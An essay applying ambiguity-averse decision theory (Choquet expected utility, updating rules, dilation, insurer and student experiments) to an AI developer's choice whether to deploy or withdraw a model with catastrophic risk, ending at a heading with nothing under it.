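Both firms in this model know the hazard. A pessimistic firm that trusted the safety threshold would have an additional reason to pace, because disaster is impossible at or below the threshold. If the firm doubted the threshold, disaster would be possible under pacing too, and the extra weight it puts on the worst outcome would again cancel out when it compared its options.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much one laboratory can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each considers only its own share of the hazard its speed adds, but gains all of the advantage from arriving sooner. In an illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the laboratories race and 6% under a common speed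 limit. If one laboratory slows to that limit on its own, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance falls to 57%.

So restraint by one laboratory helps, but it achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. A developer with γ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 would count this 18-point reduction as only 12.6 points, because the catastrophe remains possible either way.

Competition does not always produce a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms pursue AGI at a negative expected value only when the market exceeds a critical size. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may instead wait too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments. Tan's follower gains no such information by waiting.

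Restraint may also be safe at first and become dangerous later. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that the presence of a rival limits a developer's delay to 12 months, about the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. One policy in this scenario puts extra computing power into safety research, delays development within that limit and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. A developer in that position need not assume from the first day that its rival's deployment is inevitable.

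### Neither buying nor selling

Ambiguity aversion can also keep a developer from acting when no rival is involved, like Asano's investor, who neither buys nor sells over a range of prices. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, had already proved that such a range exists for an ambiguity-averse investor whose initial wealth is certain and who can buy an uncertain asset or sell it short, betting against it without owning it. In the working-paper version (1988), they report that the range widens as uncertainty aversion increases.

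Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, give the example of an asset that pays 1 in a low state and 3 in a high state. The investor has linear utility and assigns a capacity of 0.3 to the low state and 0.4 to the high state. The asset is worth 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 to the investor as a buyer. For a short seller, the high state is the bad one, so it gets a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the expected cost of selling short is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. The investor therefore neither buys nor sells short at prices between 1.8 and 2.4.

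In the running example, the linear firm that used Yager's rule, with v(N) = 0.68 and v(C) = 0.03, values deploying at −25.2. The opposite bet, which loses 10 if there is no catastrophe and gains 100 if there is one, is worth

0.03 × 100 − 0.97 × 10 = −6.7

The firm won't deploy unless it is paid at least 25.2, and it won't take the opposite bet unless it is paid at least 6.7. Dow and Werlang considered only positive prices, so their theorem doesn't cover a deployment that the firm must be paid to accept. Chateauneuf and Ventura extend the theorem to negative prices and show that the capacity need not be convex. An investor has a range of prices at which they neither buy nor sell as long as utility is concave and the capacities of every event and its opposite add up to at most one. The optimistic firm fails the second condition because its capacities, v(N) = 0.97 and v(C) = 0.32, add up to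 more than one. It values deploying at +6.7 and the opposite bet at +25.2, so it would take either side.

### Changes or final positions

Ambiguity aversion implies a preference for the status quo only if the firm values changes instead of final positions. This distinction does not matter for Dow and Werlang's investor, whose initial wealth is certain, but it matters a lot for a firm that has already deployed, because its starting position is uncertain.

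Suppose the firm can withdraw its model and remove all the danger. Withdrawing gives up 10 if the model was safe and avoids a loss of 100 if it wasn't. If the firm values withdrawal as a change from its current position, it is worth −6.7, so the firm leaves the model deployed. If the firm instead compares final positions, staying deployed is worth −25.2 and withdrawing is worth 0, so it withdraws.

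| Starting point | Possible move | Value of the change | Decision by changes | Value of final position if it moves | Value if it stays | Decision by final positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not deployed | Deploy | −25.2 | Hold back | −25.2 | 0 | Hold back |
| Deployed | Withdraw | −6.7 | Stay deployed | 0 | −25.2 | Withdraw |

The two values for withdrawal differ because the opposite bet is risky by itself but removes all risk when combined with the deployed model. Starting with nothing, the linear firm demands 6.7 to take the opposite bet. If it already has the deployed model and values final positions, it would pay up to 25.2 to get rid of the model. *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?* (Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk, 2026) draws a related distinction between short-selling something and selling something one owns.

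Lewandowski and colleagues also allow for people who refuse to trade because they cannot compare the options. In one version of this idea, from the economist Truman Bewley, people abandon the status quo only for something that is better under every probability they consider possible. The probabilities of catastrophe in the firm's core range from 0.03 to 0.32. Deploying loses money at 0.32, so a firm that has not deployed stays out. At 0.03 a deployed model is worth +6.7, so a firm that has deployed keeps it. For a firm with linear utility, Bewley's rule gives the same decisions as a pessimistic valuation of changes.

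Valuing changes from the status quo therefore reverses the burden of evidence once a model is deployed. The firm deploys a model only if v(N) is above 0.909, but withdraws a deployed one only if v(C) is above 0.091, which requires positive evidence of danger. With v(N) = 0.68 and v(C) = 0.03, it would not deploy the model, but it also would not withdraw it if it were already deployed. This is hard to defend if withdrawal removes the danger, because the danger doesn't depend on how the model came to be deployed. Any real losses from withdrawal, such as harm to customers who rely on the model, belong in the payoffs.

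Valuing changes does not always mean leaving things as they are, however. In the example with the shared worst case, deploying instead of holding back changes nothing if catastrophe happens either way, costs 20 if only deployment causes it, and gains 1 otherwise. With γ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, this change is worth

0.2 × (−20) + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.1) = −3.97

so the developer holds back. Withdrawing an already deployed model is worth +1.87 as a change, so it would do that too. The same developer deploys if it values final positions, because only then does the shared catastrophe count as the worst case of both options.

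## New evaluation results, and whether a developer should follow the rule

The firm's capacity has stayed fixed so far, but a real developer keeps testing its model, and each result should change v(N). Someone with a single probability would update it with Bayes' theorem. CEU has several updating rules, which can lead to different deployment decisions after the same result.

### Two ways to revise a capacity

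Suppose the pessimistic firm, with v(N) = 0.68 and v(C) = 0.03, has a pass-fail test for its model. The model counts as dangerous if deploying it would lead to a catastrophe. Before the test, the firm's evidence divides as follows. The split is invented but adds up to the same v(N) and v(C).

| Mass | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | The model is safe and will pass |
| 0.20 | The model is safe but could pass or fail |
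| 0.03 | The model is dangerous and will fail |
| 0.23 | The test will be right: the model is either safe and will pass, or dangerous and will fail |
| 0.06 | Nothing in particular |

When the model passes, Dempster-Shafer updating treats the result as a second, completely reliable evaluator and combines it with the first using Dempster's rule. This removes the 0.03, which a pass rules out, and each remaining mass then supports whatever outcomes it still allows. The 0.20 and the 0.23 now both support safety. Only the 0.06 still allows a catastrophe, so the weight on catastrophe is 0.06 divided by the remaining 0.97, or 0.062.

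Generalized Bayesian updating applies Bayes' theorem to every probability in the core and keeps the highest resulting probability of catastrophe. In the worst case, the 0.20 belongs to safe models that fail, the 0.23 to dangerous models that fail, and the 0.06 to dangerous models that pass. A pass then has probability only 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54, so the weight on catastrophe is 0.06/0.54, or 0.111.

The linear firm has a break-even weight of 0.091, so it deploys under Dempster-Shafer updating, where the value of deployment is +3.2, and holds back under generalized Bayesian updating, where it is −2.2.

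Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, give formulas that work for any capacity. Writing v̄ for the conjugate capacity, the weight on catastrophe after evidence E is

- Dempster-Shafer: v̄(C and E) / v̄(E)
- generalized Bayesian: v̄(C and E) / [v(N and E) + v̄(C and E)]

Their third rule, optimistic updating, gives 1 − v(N and E)/v(E), which is zero here. With an ordinary probability, all three formulas reduce to Bayes' theorem. Eichberger and colleagues prefer the generalized Bayesian rule because it treats the good and bad outcomes symmetrically.

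That rule is also the least precise. A lemma in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the rule's intervals always contain those of Dempster's rule. A firm that starts with total ignorance can't learn anything under the rule, because the firm's initial core includes probabilities of both 0 and 1 for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem cannot change either, however strong the data.

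### When a surprise adds ambiguity

For a neo-additive firm, let d = γ + λ be the total extra weight on the worst and best outcomes. Eichberger and colleagues prove that generalized Bayesian updating on evidence E changes it to

d / (d + (1 − d) × P(E))

and leaves the ratio of γ to λ alone. If d is 0.2 and the firm gave the result a probability of 0.1, the new d is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. Eichberger and colleagues interpret this as a loss of confidence. If P made the result look unlikely, the firm has less reason to trust P.

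The formula raises both extra weights even when the news is good. With γ = λ = 0.1 and a catastrophe probability of 0.05, the linear firm values deploying at −5.4. Suppose its model then does far better on a safety test than expected, a result that had a probability of 0.1 and cuts the probability of catastrophe to 0.005. Both weights rise to 0.357, and the value of deploying falls to −29.4. Dempster-Shafer updating lowers the value further, to −51.4, because it turns every neo-additive firm with any pessimism into a complete pessimist, in this case with γ = 0.556 and λ = 0.

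The generalized Bayesian rule can never reduce d, because P(E) is never above 1, and Dempster-Shafer updating can never reduce γ. A firm that wants to become less pessimistic as its evidence improves therefore has to choose a new capacity instead of relying on either rule.

The amount of detail in a test report also affects d more than it should. Suppose a test has ten parts, and P gives the model an independent 50% chance of passing each. Any complete record of the results has probability 1/1,024, so reading it raises d from 0.2 to 0.996. If the firm learns only that the model passed five parts, d rises to 0.50. Learning which five parts the model passed therefore makes the firm's ambiguity almost complete, even though that detail may have no bearing on safety.

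### Tests that widen the interval

Dilation occurs when every possible result of a test widens the interval of probabilities for an event. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, describe a trial with two patients, Oreta and Tang. A fair randomization gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2. Seeing who got which treatment removes the symmetry, and because we know nothing about the treatments, the probability could then be anything from 0 to 1, whichever patient got treatment I.

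The same thing can happen to a developer. Suppose everybody agrees that P(C) is 0.05 and that the model has an even chance of passing a new test, but nobody knows how passing relates to danger. The probability of catastrophe after a pass is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 if dangerous models always pass and 0 if they always fail, so the interval after a pass runs from 0 to 0.10. By the same reasoning, the interval after a failure also runs from 0 to 0.10.

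Gong and Meng trace dilation to missing information about how two things are related, and argue that no automatic rule can supply it. That seems right. The wide interval accurately describes what the firm knows after the test, but problems arise when the firm acts on the worst end of it.

Without the test, the linear firm puts a weight of 0.05 on catastrophe and values deployment at +4.5. After a pass, both updating rules give a weight of 0.10, which lowers the value of deployment to −1, so the firm does not deploy. It also does not deploy after a failure. Yet no single probability would justify refusing to deploy in both cases, because the probabilities of catastrophe after a pass and after a failure have to average 0.05 and cannot both be 0.10.

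### Abandoned plans and refused tests

Before the test, the firm can evaluate complete plans:

| Plan | Value before the test |
|---|---|
| Deploy whatever the result | +4.5 |
| Deploy only after a pass | −0.5 |
| Deploy only after a failure | −0.5 |
| Never deploy | 0 |

(The capacity behind these values is a lower envelope that is not convex, but maxmin expected utility gives the same numbers.)

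The firm's best plan is to deploy whatever the test shows, but it will hold back after seeing either result. If preparing the launch costs 1 and the firm must pay before the result arrives, it will pay, because the plan is still worth +3.5. It will then hold back and lose 1 for certain, when it could have avoided the loss by doing nothing. A firm that foresees this change of mind would refuse even a free test, and would pay up to 4.5 to avoid seeing the result.

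Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, consider such behaviour absurd and take it as evidence that Ellsberg's choices were never rational. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after somebody explained its implications. On their view, a person who prefers the known urn should be embarrassed to find that the same preference leads them to avoid information or pay money for nothing.

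Sticking to the plan has its own drawback. The working-paper version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), illustrates it with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow. A bettor can pay 3 for a bet that returns 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she chooses between a prize of 10 on black and the same prize on red.

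If she buys, her best plan is to choose red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3. This plan is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If the price were above 3.33, she wouldn't buy, and her best plan would be black, worth 3.33. Although the bets and her information about the ball are the same in both cases, her later choice between black and red depends on whether she has already spent the money, a fact economics students are taught to disregard.

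Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a different explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so it is sensible to be wary. People then carry this habit into experiments where nobody is manipulating anything. A developer might also have good reason to be wary, for instance if the team that designed the safety test is rewarded for launching. But then the developer should model the team's incentives, which doesn't require ambiguity aversion.

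### What defenders reply

Consequentialism requires that choices after a result depend only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency requires that people carry out the plan they thought best. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009) explain in *Neo-additive capacities and updating* that CEU can satisfy both only if the capacity is an ordinary probability. Siniscalchi concludes in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theorist can keep any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity.

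Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. A sensible person predicts what they will do after the result and picks the best plan that they will actually follow. On this account, the firm refuses the test because taking it would also hand the decision to its later self, not because it objects to information. If the firm could bind itself to a plan, a free test could never hurt, because it could bind itself to ignore the result.

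Siniscalchi changes the urn example to show the trade-off. Without information, a bettor's best option is worth 3.33. If she learns whether the ball is yellow and can commit to a plan, she can get 6.67. If she learns it but can't commit, she gets 3.33, so the information has no value to her unless she can commit.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably flush away cigarettes to guard against an urge. But they think ambiguity is different, because the decision-maker chose the model that causes the conflict and could choose another. Siniscalchi answers that a theorist should not call people irrational if they have thought about their preferences and still hold them. This defends people who are content with their preferences, but it is less help to a developer deciding which preferences to adopt.

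The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff reply by giving up consequentialism instead. The firm updates its beliefs so that its original plan still looks best. In the deployment example, it could discard every probability of catastrophe above 0.091 after seeing the result, and then deploy as planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the firm is fitting its beliefs to its plan rather than to the facts. Siniscalchi responds that the approach is meant to make updating depend on the plan, though he shares some of their unease. The unease seems justified for a safety decision, since an outsider would see a developer that had decided to launch and then dropped the estimates that weighed against launching.

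A third approach, by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, keeps both properties but restricts the set of probabilities. The set must be "rectangular", meaning that if it contains two probabilities, it also contains any combination that takes the chances of the test results from one and the chances of catastrophe given those results from the other. The firm would then have to include the case in which catastrophe has a probability of 0.10 both after a pass and after a failure. Its overall P(C) could therefore be 0.10, and it would refuse to deploy from the start. Its choices would be consistent only because it no longer treated the agreed 0.05 as known.

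Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that the Bayesian alternative isn't fully rational either. They imagine a health official deciding whether to introduce a vaccine that will prevent some babies' deaths and may cause others, with unknown probabilities. Picking arbitrary probabilities would make the official's choices consistent, but the official could hardly defend them to bereaved parents. Gilboa and colleagues think rationality includes having reasons for one's beliefs, and that this can conflict with consistency. When it does, people can fall back on a default or be cautious about the worst case, though neither approach is perfect.

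Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the literature has failed to defend Ellsberg's choices as rational, but he thinks that a person facing ambiguity should look for robust options, and that such choices may legitimately depend on which other options are available.

### Bradley's case for confidence

Even a developer that is willing to be cautious must decide how much ambiguity to allow for. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, thinks that most theories neglect this question. Insurers, for example, need the probability of rare hurricanes, but the science does not settle it. One assessment in Florida used 972 models. The standard record of Atlantic hurricanes that reached the United States has about 300 storms, only a third of them major, so past data are little help in telling good models from bad ones.

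An insurer that used the worst case among all plausible models would charge prices that nobody would pay. Insurers commonly average the models, but Bradley doubts that this makes sense when the models rest on different assumptions. Insurers also still get different averages from different vendors. Choosing a smaller set of models requires a criterion that the usual theories do not provide.

Bradley proposes a series of nested sets of probabilities. The smallest contains the best estimates, and each larger set supports vaguer claims with more confidence. Scientists determine the sets, and the decision-maker chooses how much confidence to require, which may reasonably be more when the stakes are higher. Under this proposal, new evidence can narrow the range the decision-maker needs to consider without changing the best estimate, which the neo-additive updating rules never allow.

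Suppose the developer's best estimate of P(C) is 0.05, its medium-confidence range is 0.03 to 0.08, and its high-confidence range is 0.03 to 0.32. It might accept medium confidence for a deployment at a tenth of full scale, which has an expected value of at least +0.12 across the medium-confidence range. It might demand high confidence for full deployment, which it would then refuse because the expected value falls to −25.2 at the top of the high-confidence range. A linear CEU firm with a fixed weight of 0.32 on C would refuse both deployments.

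If the firm adjusts the set to the stakes, it would accept each of ten such small deployments separately but refuse all ten together, so it needs a rule for what counts as one decision. Bradley leaves CEU aside because its inputs are not probabilities. But his question applies equally to CEU, since somebody has to decide how far below one v(N) + v(C) should be.

### Keeping the evidence apart from the attitude

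Bradley's sets come from the evidence, and the required confidence comes from the decision-maker. A regulator would like the same separation, to see whether a developer is ignoring evidence or is just more willing to accept uncertainty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest a good test, which is that a theory meaningfully separates beliefs from tastes only if new information changes the beliefs but not the tastes.

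| Rule | Where the evidence goes | Where the attitude to ambiguity goes |
|---|---|---|
| CEU | The capacity | The same capacity |
| Maxmin | The set of probabilities | Always the worst case, though a cautious person may also pick a larger set |
| Variational | A penalty for each probability | The same penalties |
| Smooth ambiguity | Probabilities of the rival estimates | The curvature of a second function |
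| Bradley's confidence | The nested sets | The level of confidence required |

CEU does badly in its general form, because a v(N) of 0.68 could reflect either limited evidence or pessimism. The neo-additive version does better if the firm interprets d as ambiguity and γ/d as pessimism. Generalized Bayesian updating then passes Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, because it changes d but not γ/d. Dempster-Shafer updating fails, because an evaluation result makes the firm completely pessimistic.

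Variational preferences add a penalty to the expected utility under each probability and then take the lowest total. A large penalty on a probability may mean that the evidence counts against it or that the firm isn't very worried about being wrong. Ericson and Kruse favour this model for catastrophic risk because they think it could cover all the others. But it cannot cover an optimistic CEU firm, because variational preferences are always averse to uncertainty.

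The smooth model most cleanly separates a firm's beliefs from its attitude to ambiguity. Suppose the firm assigns probability 0.931 to the estimate P(C) = 0.03 and 0.069 to the estimate P(C) = 0.32, which average to 0.05. Deployment has an expected value of +6.7 under the lower estimate and −25.2 under the higher one. A firm that is neutral about ambiguity takes the weighted average, +4.5, and deploys. An ambiguity-averse firm first applies a concave function φ to the two values. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/10), deployment is equivalent to a certain payoff of −2.9, so the firm does not deploy. After a new test, the firm updates the two probabilities by Bayes' theorem and leaves φ unchanged.

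The smooth model requires the firm to put probabilities on the rival estimates, but the firm left expected utility because it couldn't justify a probability. The model also doesn't solve the problem with plans, because a firm with a curved φ can still change its mind after a test.

### One probability and a concave utility

Someone who finds this unattractive can still be very cautious using expected utility. The logarithmic firm refuses to deploy when P(C) is 0.05. A firm with relative risk aversion of 3, which is not extreme, has the utility function −1/wealth² and deploys only if P(C) is below about 0.0042, compared with 0.091 for the linear firm.

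Unlike the neo-additive firm with γ = 0.1, this firm will deploy if the evidence of safety becomes good enough. The firm never pays to avoid a free test, it carries out its plans, and the level of detail in a report can affect its decision only if the detail is informative.

Disagreement among evaluators can also lead a Bayesian firm to delay a launch, without any ambiguity aversion, if further tests could settle it. Take the linear firm with the same two estimates, 0.03 and 0.32. If it must decide now, it deploys and expects +4.5. If a test could reveal which estimate was right, it would deploy only if that estimate was 0.03, and expect 0.931 × 6.7, or about +6.2. It should therefore wait for the test if the delay would reduce its payoff by less than about 1.7. A firm that was sure the probability was 0.05 would have no reason to wait.

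This firm can't treat a well-supported estimate of 0.005 differently from a guess of 0.005 when no more evidence is coming. With relative risk aversion of 3, it refuses in both cases. A Bayesian would say this is correct, because a chance of one in 200 is equally bad however the firm arrived at the number.

The harder problem is choosing the starting estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The same firm deploys at a probability of 0.001 and refuses at 0.25, so this estimate can determine the decision however concave the firm's utility is. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), replying to their critics in *Rejoinder*, accept that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. For most products, later results would gradually correct a bad starting estimate, but a developer that underestimates the probability of catastrophe may cause one before it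 can correct the estimate.

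## How people, insurers and AI developers act on conflicting risk estimates

A developer without a good starting estimate is much like an insurer whose advisers disagree about hurricanes. Several experiments have put professional insurers and students in that position. Many were cautious, but how cautious they were depended on more than the range of probabilities they faced.

### What insurers charge

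Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, surveyed 80 people at American insurance companies, about two thirds of them actuaries. The insurers imagined covering 1,000 homes, each of which might suffer $100,000 of damage from a fire, flood or hurricane. Two modelling firms had estimated the yearly probability of damage in one of three ways:

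- precise: both firms estimated 1%
- imprecise: both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%
- conflicting: one firm confidently estimated 0.5% and the other 2%

Every insurer saw each hazard once and each kind of estimate once, and named the lowest premium they would charge for a year's cover, excluding administrative costs. The averages in the table are geometric means, which a few very high premiums distort less than arithmetic means.

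| One-year premium | Precise | Imprecise | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, average | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood, average | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane, average | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards, average | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All hazards, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike ambiguity, because they charged on average 25% more for imprecise estimates and 30% more for conflicting ones than for a precise estimate of 1%. But an insurer who didn't mind ambiguity and averaged the two figures, 0.5% and 2%, would get 1.25% and also charge 25% more. Applied to the $1,281 charged for precise estimates, that increase gives $1,601, almost exactly what the insurers charged for imprecise ones.

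The paper tries to correct for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but it subtracts $1,125 for the ambiguous cases instead of the correct $1,250. With the correct figure, the mean surcharge is $857 for imprecise estimates and $823 for conflicting ones, compared with $632 for precise ones. Ambiguity still raises the surcharge, but the increase is more than a third smaller than the published figures imply.

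The medians are better evidence of pessimism. With a precise estimate, the median premium equalled the expected loss of $1,000, with no markup for risk. The median rose to $1,500 for imprecise estimates and $1,925 for conflicting ones, which correspond to weights of 1.5% and 1.925% on the loss. In a Hurwicz capacity, the pessimism weight α would be 0.67 for imprecision and 0.95 for conflict. By this measure, insurers whose advisers disagreed set premiums almost as if the higher risk estimate were correct.

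It is less clear that insurers treat conflict as worse than imprecision. In an earlier survey, 78 French actuaries charged more for conflict, and Cabantous and colleagues expected the same from the Americans. Across all hazards, the Americans' average premiums differed by only 4.5%, which could easily be due to chance. For fire, they charged 8% less under conflict, a barely significant difference, though the gap was wider for a 20-year contract.

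Disagreement also damaged the advisers' reputation, mainly for fire. All 26 insurers who saw two firms agree on a precise fire risk thought both firms competent, compared with 15 of the 25 who saw them disagree. The difference was small enough to be chance for floods and hurricanes. About half the insurers who saw two firms agree on exactly 1% for hurricanes found something unusual about the estimates. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers expect experts to agree only where there is plenty of past data. By that standard, disagreement about the risk of an AI catastrophe should not count heavily against the evaluators.

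### The same range, but different choices

In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) tested whether people react the same way when two experts both say "0 to 20%" as when one says "0%" and the other says "20%". Both cases give the same lower envelope, so people would react identically if only the range of probabilities mattered. The participants were 61 engineering students in Paris, who made hypothetical choices between a sure loss and a possible loss of €1,000.

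When both experts put the probability at exactly 10%, the students considered the possible loss as bad as losing €146 for certain. The equivalent certain loss was €221 when both experts gave a range of 0 to 20%, and €102 when one said 0% and the other said 20%. Compared with a known probability, imprecise estimates made the students more cautious and conflicting estimates made them less cautious.

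Baillon and colleagues also worked out matching probabilities, the known probabilities of loss that the students would treat as equivalent to the experts' estimates. These were 0.19 for the imprecise estimate and 0.06 for the conflicting ones. The researchers attribute the difference to people giving extra weight to experts who sound certain, as an expert who says "0" does.

A second experiment, with 61 students in Rotterdam, supports this explanation only weakly. Baillon and colleagues asked these students directly how likely the loss was. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average answer was 91%, only one point above the midpoint. At a midpoint of 10%, the matching probability was again high, at 0.16, when the experts gave imprecise estimates, but it no longer differed from 0.10 when they disagreed. Both experiments found that students overweighted an unlikely loss when the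 experts were imprecise, but neither found this when precise experts disagreed.

Logarithmic pooling can reproduce part of this pattern. Suppose an expert who says "0 to 20%" has the triplet [0, 0.8, 0.2], and the two confident experts have [0, 1, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Pooling gives the loss a plausibility of 0.20 in the imprecise case and 0 in the conflicting case, because a zero from one expert makes the pooled value zero whatever the other's estimate. These results are not far from the Paris students' 0.19 and 0.06. Yager's rule reverses the order, giving 0.04 for imprecision and 0.20 for conflict. Logarithmic pooling does not match the students' answers at high probabilities, however. If both experts say 80% to 100%, it gives the loss a plausibility of 1, while the students' matching probability was 0.86.

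The difference between vague and conflicting experts is large enough to change the deployment decision. Baillon and colleagues summarize the matching probabilities with a straight line, which has the same form as a neo-additive capacity. For imprecision, the Paris averages imply an extra weight of about 0.095 on the worse outcome and 0.035 on the better one. With a reference probability of 0.05, the linear firm's weight on catastrophe would then be

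0.095 + 0.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.139

and deploying would be worth −5.2. For conflict, the line gives a weight of about 0.028 and a value of +7.0. A firm with these attitudes would hold back if its evaluators agreed on a vague range, and deploy if they confidently contradicted each other. This is an extrapolation, since the lowest midpoint in the experiments was 10% and the line was only meant to summarize the data. For conflict it even implies slightly negative extra weights, which a neo-additive capacity doesn't allow.

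CEU can accommodate such behaviour by using one capacity for vague experts and another for conflicting ones. The range of estimates doesn't determine the capacity, so CEU then needs a theory of how people form it.

In other experiments, people disliked conflict between sources more than imprecision. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two equally believable sources that disagreed. The preference was strong when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. They also considered conflicting sources less credible. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a framework paper from 2025, similarly separates ignorance about the facts from doubt about the sources reporting them.

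People's aversion to conflicting estimates may also depend on the alternative they are offered. In an experiment described by Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023) in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, people chose between a sure $5 and a lottery with a prize of up to $120. The chance of winning was given either as a range, such as 25% to 75%, or as two conflicting figures, such as 25% and 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025) reports results from what appears to be the same experiment. People treated the two kinds of lottery alike when the alternative was a sure amount, but overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one when they chose between the two directly.

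No capacity can explain a true reversal of this sort, because CEU gives each option the same value whatever the alternative is. But people may have disliked conflict slightly all along. A slight dislike could go undetected in choices against a sure $5 and still determine a direct choice between two otherwise identical lotteries.

### Gains, losses and unlikely events

Ellsberg's bettors were trying to win money at moderate odds, whereas deployment combines a likely gain with an unlikely loss. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann compared such cases in one experiment, reported in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015) and later published as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018). Each of the 501 participants faced one type of bet and chose to draw a chip from either a bag with a known mix of colours or one with an unknown mix. They picked their own colour for the unknown bag in advance,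 so they had no reason to think the experimenters had rigged it. Two-colour bags represented a 50% chance and ten-colour bags a 10% chance.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Same, without near-neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |
| 10% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 58% | 57% |

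Participants as a whole tended to avoid the unknown bag only in the first of these bets, which is Ellsberg's own. For every bet, a majority gave later answers that showed them to be neutral or nearly neutral toward ambiguity, and the last column leaves them out. The rest showed a fourfold pattern, avoiding ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses and seeking it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

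For an unlikely loss, most participants chose the unknown bag, but most of those with clear preferences avoided it, so the conclusion depends on whom we count. Only 25 people had clear preferences. Based on the percentages, 39 of the 48 near-neutral people chose the unknown bag, which is more than we would expect if they were indifferent.

The last bet in the table, with an unlikely loss and a likely gain, most resembles deployment. Participants had no significant preference in the direct choice. Kocher and colleagues also looked for the known chance of losing that people considered equivalent to the unknown bag. The median was 12% instead of 10%, which suggests mild aversion to ambiguity.

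The fourfold pattern is a problem for standard CEU. Suppose someone considers the two colours interchangeable, so both have the same capacity. If they avoid the unknown bag for a gain, that capacity is lower than the capacity of a known 50% chance. But the weight on a loss is one minus the capacity of the other colour, so they must give the loss more weight with the unknown bag and avoid it there too. Explaining why someone would avoid the unknown bag for gains but choose it for losses requires separate capacities for gains and losses, as in cumulative prospect theory. Only the smaller group of people with clear preferences contradicts CEU, because the difference between 39% and 48% in the full sample could be due to chance.

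Other studies agree more about gains than about losses. *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* reviews earlier work and reports that most studies find ambiguity aversion for fairly likely gains, but only a minority find it for fairly likely losses. Dewitt, Lam and colleagues (2024) found that attitudes to ambiguity switched with likelihood for gains, as expected, but that people were averse at every likelihood for losses. *Risk and ambiguous choices*, an experiment at Indian universities, found that ambiguity seeking was the most common choice.

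Evidence of caution about unlikely losses is stronger among professionals. In *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) had actuaries and other economically trained people set prices both as insurance firms and as customers. Participants in both roles were averse to ambiguity when losses were unlikely, and less so as losses became more likely. The aversion was greater when they acted as firms.

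A developer also decides as a group, and much of the harm may fall on others, but neither seems to change attitudes to ambiguity much. Minnich and Lange (2023), in *Ambiguity Attitudes of Individuals and Groups in Gain and Loss Domains*, found no significant difference between groups and individuals in their main sample. *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) found no systematic difference between people deciding about their own losses and people deciding about someone else's. Neither experiment involved anything like a catastrophe.

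People also differ a great deal. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Someone who is ambiguity averse in the CEU sense will hold equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets over a range of prices, much as Dow and Werlang's investor refuses to trade over a range.

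A model with this feature, which CEU and several of its rivals can produce, fitted 43% of people better than a model that gives every state probability 1/3, while the equal-probability model was the better fit for 45%. The estimated aversion to ambiguity was only mild on average. CEU therefore describes some people reasonably well, but we can't predict that a developer will be cautious just because it faces ambiguity.

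### What AI developers did with unresolved evidence

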